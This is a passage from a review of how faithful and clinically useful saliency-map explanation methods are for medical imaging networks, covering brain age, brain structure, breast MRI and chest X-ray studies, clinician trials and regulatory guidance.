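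Agreement with known anatomy is still a common check. Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research*, compare maps from LRP, Integrated Gradients and Guided Grad-CAM with a map from a large meta-analysis, which they treat as the ground truth. *Parcel2Progression* (2026), which presents a newer diagnostic model, reports that the model's maps concentrate on the hippocampus and nearby structures, consistent with established patterns of shrinkage. A perfectly faithful map would fail this check if the network had learned to recognise patients from something unexpected, such as the scanner. Like the maps in the paracingulate sulcus study, these maps can also agree with anatomy without showing what the network used.

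### Brain age

Other networks estimate a person's age from a brain scan. The errors interest researchers because a brain that looks older than it is may be a sign of disease. Hofmann and colleagues explained such a model with LRP and tested whether the maps reflected known features of ageing. The model combined networks trained on three kinds of MRI scan, and its estimates were off by 3.9 years on average.

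In 1,855 people, the strongest relation between anatomy and relevance was in the right lateral ventricle, a fluid-filled space that expands with age. The larger it was, the more its voxels contributed to a high age estimate, with a correlation of 0.69. In 42 of 68 cortical regions, thinner cortex went with higher relevance, but the average correlation was only −0.20. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, had a stronger relation than the researchers expected, with a correlation of −0.52 between relevance and grey matter volume on the left side.

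Comparing numbers across the whole brain is much better than looking at a few maps, but these correlations may overstate how closely the maps track anatomy. Hofmann and colleagues set up the model so that the relevance in a map adds up to the difference between the person's estimated age and the group's average age. Older people therefore usually have more total relevance, and they also tend to have larger ventricles and a thinner cortex. Even a map that gave every region a fixed share of the total would show some of these correlations. Comparing people of the same estimated age would remove this effect.

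The maps did not consistently highlight perivascular spaces, the tiny fluid-filled channels around blood vessels. These spaces are known to become more extensive with age, and their total volume correlated with age at 0.40 in this sample. The reason may be redundancy, since the spaces often occur together with white matter lesions, which an earlier study by the same research group had found relevant to the model's estimates.

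LRP may also have hidden the network's use of these spaces, because it gives no relevance to a voxel with a value of zero, and fluid has an intensity near zero on one of the kinds of scan. A black baseline hides the evidence in a black patch in a similar way. Hofmann and colleagues therefore also measured relevance just outside the spaces but found no increase there either, which makes it more likely that the network did not use them.

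### Regions that help the network without being diseased

Redundancy makes a faithful map leave out voxels that are related to a disease, and suppressor variables make it include voxels that are not. A suppressor variable is statistically unrelated to the answer but helps the network interpret another variable that is related to it.

Suppose the volume of the hippocampus depends on head size and disease. In simplified units, let

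$$x_1 = h - d, \qquad x_2 = h$$

where $x_1$ is hippocampal volume, $x_2$ is head size, and $d$ is 1 for patients and 0 for healthy people. Head size $h$ varies from person to person and is unrelated to the disease. A small hippocampus could mean disease or just a small head. The network can solve the problem exactly by computing $x_2 - x_1 = d$.

Head size alone does not indicate who is ill, yet it has as large a weight in this network as the hippocampus, so a faithful map has to mark both. A doctor who read the map as showing the effects of the disease would wrongly conclude that the disease affects head size. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) uses a similar two-variable example and notes that for linear models, the scores from gradient-based methods and LRP reduce to the weights, so these methods must give importance to suppressors such as head size.

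Image processing can also create suppressors. Blurring a scan that contains random noise makes neighbouring voxels share some of that noise. A network can then use a voxel just outside a lesion to estimate the noise inside it and subtract that noise. *EXACT* (2024), which describes a platform for testing explanation methods, explains this effect for synthetic images. Blurring is routine in brain imaging, and the scans in the pain and rejection dataset were also blurred.

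Several tests measure how often methods highlight suppressors. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines a feature as important only if it is statistically related to the answer. Many popular methods did poorly on artificial data built to this definition. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) extends the idea to non-linear problems and tests sixteen methods on three kinds of model. Its images contain four-block shapes on various backgrounds. One of these is blurred noise, which turns background pixels into suppressors, and the methods highlighted these pixels too.

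Two later studies use images closer to real scans. *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* (2023) places artificial lesions in brain images, so the researchers know exactly where the signal is. It uses these images to compare networks first trained on other brain scans with networks first trained on ordinary photographs. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses both the artificial lesions and the block shapes to test methods when suppressors are present.

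All these tests count a highlighted suppressor as a false positive. That is right if the map is meant to show where the disease is. But if the network uses the suppressor, leaving it out makes the map less faithful to the network. A method could therefore do well on these tests by omitting some of the information the network uses.

### Real scans with a known answer

Siegel and colleagues wanted a test with a known answer without adding anything to the scans, so they changed what the networks had to predict. They used about 45,000 scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health study.

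A network trained to predict the volume of the hippocampus may not look at the hippocampus. It could estimate the volume from the size of the ventricles, since both change with age. A map that highlights the ventricles could therefore be wrong, or it could correctly show that the network took this shortcut. To remove the shortcut, Siegel and colleagues used principal component analysis to find patterns of variation shared across many brain measurements, excluding those of the target region. They subtracted the part of the target measurement that these patterns could predict and trained the network to predict the rest, which depends mainly on local anatomy.

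The researchers checked the result by blanking out the target region and training again. For the pallidum, a small structure deep in the brain, a network trained on full scans explained 74% of the variation in the corrected measurement, while one trained on scans without the pallidum explained none. The correction worked less well for the brain stem, where a network trained without the region still explained 31%.

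The table shows results for eight targets. A method "finds" a region if that region is among the three highest-scoring for that person. A map has a false alarm if it contains strong scores more than 2 cm from the target.

| Target | Found by Grad-CAM (%) | Found by SmoothGrad (%) | False alarms, four versions of LRP (%) | False alarms, SmoothGrad (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, intensity | 71 | 99 | 11–45 | 1 |
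| Putamen, intensity | 0 | 99 | 26–48 | 1 |
| Caudate, volume | 84 | 100 | 29–59 | 0 |
| Hippocampus, volume | 6 | 99 | 41–72 | 0 |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0 | 99 | 86–99 | 4 |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 14 | 100 | 63–86 | 22 |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 68 | 99 | 23–35 | 5 |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 61 | 99 | 8–22 | 2 |

SmoothGrad also did best at locating white matter lesions, whose positions vary between people. The same overall pattern appeared with a second network design. Siegel and colleagues smoothed all the maps and kept only the top 1% of scores, so the results describe processed maps. Other cut-offs did not change the ranking of the methods.

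They suggest that Grad-CAM and the usual LRP settings suit photographs better than brains. Grad-CAM's coarse grid can miss small structures, though using earlier layers with finer grids did not solve the problem. LRP's usual rules give more weight to positive evidence and tend to highlight sharp changes in brightness, such as the edges of the ventricles. LRP and Grad-CAM did better than SmoothGrad on ImageNet photographs, reversing the ranking for brains. The comparison is not quite fair, because the "correct" explanation for a photograph was the outline of the object, so a faithful map of a network that relies on the background would score badly.

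The tendency to highlight the ventricles matters for studies that use LRP, including the brain-age study by Hofmann and colleagues. Siegel and colleagues trained their own brain-age network and compared its maps for 142 people with multiple sclerosis with those for matched healthy people. The ventricles contributed more to the patients' age estimates in maps from LRP, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, but less in maps from SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT and the gradient multiplied by the input. A researcher who used only one method could therefore reach either conclusion, depending on the method. The strong relation between ventricles and relevance that Hofmann and colleagues found may come partly from LRP itself, although their LRP settings may behave differently from the four that Siegel and colleagues tested.

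### Can these scans settle which methods are faithful?

Siegel and colleagues treat any strong score far from the target as an error by the explanation method, but their own correction makes this doubtful. To predict how much larger a hippocampus is than expected from the rest of the brain, a network needs information about the rest of the brain. Those other regions are suppressors, which predict nothing when the hippocampus is blanked out, so the blanking test can't rule out that the network uses them. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that medical explanations should give priority to regions directly related to the target. On that view, SmoothGrad is the best of these methods for locating the signal, though it may not be the best for describing the network.

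This helps reconcile the study with the results of Thomas and colleagues, who found SmoothGrad relatively unfaithful. They measured which voxels the network needed, and they used brain activity data, a different LRP rule and a different noise setting for SmoothGrad. DeepLIFT and the gradient multiplied by the input did well in both studies, but Siegel and colleagues prefer SmoothGrad, partly because it needs no baseline. In a structural scan, a voxel with a value of zero usually lies outside the brain, so zero makes little sense as a baseline for brain tissue.

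*NormMoX* (2026) offers another solution for a network that classifies autism. The network receives 185 measurements of anatomy and 136 of the connections between brain areas, each expressed as a deviation from what is typical. An input of all zeros therefore represents a typical brain, and Integrated Gradients can start from that instead of an empty image.

*NormMoX* tests faithfulness by resetting measurements to the typical values that Integrated Gradients uses as its baseline, then recording how much worse the network becomes at separating autistic people from the comparison group. This avoids creating impossible brains with missing regions, though a mixture of typical and unusual measurements may still be unlike any real person's. The shared baseline also gives Integrated Gradients an advantage over methods that use another baseline or none. Replacing a measurement with the value from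 a randomly chosen healthy person would be a more independent test.

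## Explanations of medical scans in the clinic

The problem of how to replace the removed parts of an image also arises in tests on breast scans. In September 2026, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compared four ways of removing patches from breast MRI scans. With one of them, no explanation method did clearly better than a random map. A doctor reading a scan cannot run such tests and has to judge an explanation by how sensible it looks.

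### Four ways to remove a patch

The researchers used 1,022 MRI samples, each showing one breast and labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They trained a vision transformer to classify the scans, using 792 samples for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. In a vision transformer, learned weights called attention control how much information passes between the patches of a scan.

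They tested seven explanation methods. Last-layer attention and attention rollout display the attention weights themselves, so their maps are the same for every class. Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR use the gradient of one class's score, so their maps differ between "benign" and "malignant".

For the deletion test, the researchers painted the patches black, white or the darkest shade in that scan, or they used attention masking, which leaves the picture alone and blocks the network's attention to the patch. These are the areas under the deletion curve for the class-specific methods, where lower is better:

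| Order of removal | Black | White | Scan's darkest shade | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

The best methods scored about the same with black patches as with attention masking, but the random order scored 0.355 with black patches and 0.512 with masking. The black patches were ten standard deviations below the average brightness, darker than anything in the test scans. A few of them probably ruin the network's answer wherever they are, so a good map has no advantage over a random order. All the black-patch scores are close to one third, which is consistent with this explanation, because a network that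 gave the same three probabilities for every damaged scan would average one third over the three classes. Attention masking removes only the content of a patch, so confidence falls slowly when the patches are random and much faster when they matter.

In the researchers' figures, the methods look random only under black masking, although the researchers write that any fixed-intensity masking has this effect. With white masking, which is just as far from the average brightness, the methods scored 0.332 to 0.383, compared with 0.409 for random order. The ranking also changed less than their conclusion suggests. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were the top two in every column, with overlapping confidence intervals.

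HiResCAM ranked last with all three kinds of paint, although its designers meant it to be more faithful than Grad-CAM. In the earlier test with a network that could not use the bottom of the picture, HiResCAM was the only CAM method that never highlighted that region. The two tests used different kinds of networks, but their results suggest that one test is not enough for choosing a method.

### Maps for one class and maps for all

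The deletion test measures confidence in a single class, which gives class-specific maps an advantage over attention maps. To remove this advantage, the researchers averaged each gradient-based method's maps over the three classes. They used absolute gradients so that evidence for one class did not cancel evidence against another.

After the averaging, Gradient Attention Rollout's score with attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.409, close to last-layer attention (0.407) and attention rollout (0.413). Grad-CAM's worsened to 0.475, not far from random. Much of these methods' apparent advantage therefore came from having the class as an input. The averaging is crude and may account for some of Grad-CAM's decline, and the researchers do not claim that it is the best way to make a general map. A doctor who asks why the network answered "malignant" will usually want the class-specific map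 anyway.

The classifier was right about only 57% of the test scans and found only 53% of the malignant cases. The researchers argue that a faithful map should describe a weak network as accurately as a strong one. That follows from the definition of faithfulness, but a stronger network might rely on different evidence, so other methods might do best on it. In the malignant case that the researchers illustrate, every class-specific method highlighted the lesion, so a doctor would have had little reason to prefer the maps that did well in the deletion test.

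### Agreement with radiologists

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, measured how well saliency maps match what radiologists see. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a test set of chest X-rays, and three others did the same to show how well experts agree. The researchers compared maps from seven attribution methods with the first set of outlines, using two measures. Overlap is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover together, and hit rate is how often the map's brightest point fell inside the radiologists' outline.

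Grad-CAM generally did best, but its overlap was still 27% lower on average than the second group of radiologists', and its hit rate was 29% lower. The widest gap in overlap was for lung lesions, at 76%. Grad-CAM did worst on small or irregular findings, probably because it stretches a 14-by-14 grid over an image about 2,000 pixels wide. Its overlap was higher than the radiologists' on two findings. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, it was 56% higher.

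Agreement could be poor even when predictions were accurate. The network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.969, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But the brightest point of the map fell on the device only 36% of the time.

Saporta and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from such a mismatch whether the network or the map is at fault. The network may have used something other than the device, in which case the map is right. The other possibility, which they call "our nightmare scenario", is that the network used the device and the map is wrong, which could lead a hospital to reject a good network.

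*Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) uses eye tracking instead of outlines. On 91 chest X-rays, one radiologist's gaze had a similarity of 0.63 to the other radiologists' gaze, while the best version of Grad-CAM reached 0.44. This also measures plausibility, since a network may not use the regions a radiologist looks at.

### Clinical criteria

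Jin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, set out five criteria for explanations in medicine, based partly on a study with 30 neurosurgeons:

1. **Understandability.** Doctors can follow the explanation without technical knowledge.
2. **Clinical relevance.** It fits the way doctors reason about a case.
3. **Truthfulness.** It reflects how the model reached its decision, which is what other researchers call faithfulness.
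4. **Informative plausibility.** It looks reasonable when the model is right and unreasonable when the model is wrong.
5. **Computational efficiency.** It arrives quickly enough to use.

A method whose maps always cover the tumour would fail the fourth criterion, however good the maps look, because they would not warn a doctor when the model is wrong. Jin and colleagues require truthfulness first, since doctors use an explanation to decide whether to accept the model's answer. With an unfaithful map, a doctor may reject a correct answer because the map looks odd, or accept a wrong answer because the map looks convincing.

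Researchers tested 16 explanation methods on networks that graded brain tumours or detected torn cartilage in the knee. To measure truthfulness, they removed the areas of each scan that a method's map scored highest, then compared the loss of performance with the loss from a shuffled version of the map. On brain tumours, Guided Backpropagation, LIME and a sampling method for Shapley values beat their shuffled versions by about 0.5, on a scale where zero means no advantage. On knees, no method had any advantage. The researchers replaced the removed areas with zeros in the brain scans and with average values in the knee scans, which may explain some of the difference.

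The study also tested the methods on artificial brain scans in which the tumour's shape on one type of MRI determined the answer. LIME, which was among the best methods in the removal test, put only about 5% of its weight in the right place. Guided Backpropagation did best, with 49%.

The results for informative plausibility were also poor. With occlusion on brain tumours, the median plausibility score was 0.55 when the network was right and 0.24 when it was wrong. This was the clearest difference for any method, but the ranges overlapped too much for a doctor to recognise an error from the map. On knees, there was no difference. *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a more encouraging pattern for growths in the colon, where four algorithms were more accurate when more of the heatmap lay on the growth. This relation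 holds on average, but it may still be too weak to rely on for one patient.

The neurosurgeons understood what a heatmap was, but the highlighted areas puzzled them because the map did not show what was abnormal there. Their ratings of the maps also differed too much to be reliable (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.53). Jin and colleagues concluded that none of the 16 methods was ready for clinical use.

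### When the ugly map is the useful one

*Evaluating Explainability*, a 2026 framework for testing explanations in medical imaging, gives the example of a classifier that uses patient information in the image background to tell sick patients from healthy ones. A faithful map would highlight that background, so it would score very badly if compared with an outline of the tumour.

A doctor diagnosing one patient learns nothing about the tumour from this map. At best, it gives the doctor a reason to ignore the classifier's answer, and the doctor cannot easily check whether the classifier or the map is wrong. A developer can check by erasing the background information and running the classifier again, as researchers did with the tag on the horse photographs, and can then correct the training data. A team that had chosen its explanation method for plausibility might never have noticed the problem.

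Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020), in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, used layer-wise relevance propagation to look for faults in training data made up of microscope images of skin, breast and lung tumours. They studied three faults: a labelling bias that affected every image, an artificial mark on the images of one class, and a lack of dead tissue in the training examples. The relevance maps revealed the labelling bias and the artificial mark in a single image each, and the missing dead tissue in a few images. Reducing the labelling bias improved the AUC by about 5%.

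However, the researchers knew which faults to look for. Unsuspected faults are harder to find, and critics of post-hoc methods have pointed out that explanations can miss shortcuts altogether.

### Do explanations improve diagnosis?

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna et al., 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Trust increased in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and diagnostic decisions improved in 23 of 34. But about two thirds of the studies had ten clinicians or fewer, and some of the reported improvements came from comparing doctors who had AI help with doctors who had none. Measuring what the explanation adds requires comparing doctors who see the AI's answer with an explanation to doctors who see only the answer.

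The review's larger or better-designed studies of heatmaps were less encouraging:

| Doctors | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 35 neurosurgeons | Grading tumours on 25 brain MRI scans | Accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's answer and 88.5% with a SmoothGrad map as well |
| 28 clinicians | Diagnosing breast cancer | More detailed explanations lowered accuracy and understanding and left trust unchanged |
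| 45 emergency physicians | Reading chest X-rays for COVID-19 during normal work | Doctors did not change their diagnoses after seeing the AI's answer and a Grad-CAM map |
| 92 radiologists | Reading mammograms (2,760 decisions) | Heatmaps did not reduce reliance on wrong answers |

The extra 0.8 points the neurosurgeons gained from the map were not statistically significant, and when the map led them to change a decision, the change was for the worse 31% of the time. The mammogram study used heatmaps that researchers drew by hand, so it tested how doctors respond to a highlighted area, not how well any attribution method works.

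Some studies found that explanations helped. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of moles and melanomas. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to both diagnoses, was 2.8 percentage points higher with an AI that gave detailed explanations in dermatologists' own terms than with one that gave none. These explanations contained much more than a heatmap, which may be why they helped.

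*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports a larger gain. Three radiologists read 912 CT images first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. This gain is harder to interpret because some of it may have come from seeing the images twice.

Average accuracy can also hide how physicians perform when the AI is wrong. In a chest X-ray study, 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists, received AI advice with one of two kinds of explanation. Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?* describes a "local" explanation as one that pointed to an area of the X-ray, and a "global" one as one that gave more general reasoning and showed similar images from earlier patients. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3%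 with global ones, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. When the advice was wrong, those figures fell to 23.6% and 26.1%.

If those rates held in practice, local explanations would give better overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than a quarter of the time. But the study only compared two types of explanation, so it cannot show whether either was better than advice without an explanation. Neither type protected most physicians from wrong advice. Physicians also trusted the AI more quickly with local explanations, whether or not it was right.

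Written evidence can have a similar effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), which did not involve imaging, 46 physicians answered questions before and after seeing a language model's answer. When they were wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% with one. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time without a citation and 35% with one. Physicians were more willing to accept answers with citations, whether or not the answers were correct, though these answers may also have differed in other ways.

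Few imaging studies have tested this danger directly. Ud Din and colleagues found only six that explicitly tested safety, such as whether doctors accept wrong answers. Two had good results, two had bad ones, one was mixed and one found no effect. Both studies with good results used designs that made doctors compare alternatives, for example by presenting evidence for and against a diagnosis. In one of the studies with bad results, ten clinicians agreed with the AI in 86% of cases, even when the researchers had deliberately chosen cases that it got wrong. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) reports a survey of 33 physicians in which 88% said it was important for AI to explain a diagnosis, and half trusted false diagnoses.

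Ud Din and colleagues consider explanations based on examples or medical concepts more promising than heatmaps, but the evidence is still limited. The strongest study of examples had 118 participants, none of them medical experts. In the chest X-ray study, when the AI was right, accuracy was lower with similar images than with a highlighted area. The best evidence for concepts comes from 46 clinicians in six hospitals, who judged explanations of fetal ultrasound scans useful about three quarters of the time, though these ratings don't show that the explanations improved diagnosis.

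### The case against explaining single scans

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) call current approaches to explainable AI in health care a "false hope" in the title of their paper. They accept that explanations can help people study how a model behaves in general. According to the summary by Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, they object to using explanations for individual patients, because a doctor often has no sound way to decide whether the explanation of one prediction makes sense and falls back on intuition. Even a perfectly faithful explanation only describes how the model reached its answer, not whether the answer is right.

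Cinà and colleagues reply that this problem mostly affects images. If a map highlights a kidney, we can't tell whether the network recognised a kidney or responded to something else in the same place. But if an explanation of a patient's records picks out blood glucose and body mass index, a doctor knows what those are and can judge whether they should matter. They defend explanations of records well, but they concede most of the objection to heatmaps of scans.

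They also argue that doctors can report odd explanations and so reveal a general fault in the model. Other sceptics would rely on clinical trials instead of explanations, since medicine already uses drugs whose mechanism nobody knows. Cinà and colleagues answer that hospitals can use both, and that explanations may help developers discard an implausible model before an expensive trial. These arguments support using explanations to monitor and improve models more than using them to settle a diagnosis.

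Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, defend using such explanations in diagnosis. They note that we rely on human experts' explanations even though these often don't match how the experts actually reached their judgements. But this doesn't show that relying on unfaithful explanations is safe. Their stronger evidence is an experiment by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heatmaps than with the AI's prediction alone. The radiologists were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. The sceptics' argument would not lead us to expect this result, but the neurosurgeons and emergency physicians did not show the same benefit. Whether a heatmap helps seems to depend on the task and the design, so a hospital would need to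 test its own system.

### What laws and guidelines ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This is a demand for comprehensibility, but the Act does not prescribe a test of whether an explanation is faithful. A readable map could therefore appear to comply while misdescribing the network. Ud Din and colleagues warn regulators that the evidence does not support the assumption that any explanation makes AI safer.

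Expert guidelines are more specific but have no legal force. *FUTURE-AI* (2021), a set of consensus recommendations for medical imaging, advises developers to involve clinicians early and to use concepts that matter for the diagnosis. It also suggests that an explanation can increase trust by identifying signs of disease that doctors already know. This makes plausibility a reason for trust, which is risky unless someone has first checked that the explanation is faithful.

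*Evaluating Explainability* recommends measuring faithfulness and plausibility separately, then assessing whether the explanation helps with the clinical task. *Closing the trust gap in medical imaging AI*, a summary of a 2026 article in the *American Journal of Roentgenology*, similarly puts technical robustness first, followed by fit to the task and adaptation to the system's users. It divides the work among developers, vendors and hospitals, so the doctor reading the scan does not have to judge the explanation method alone.
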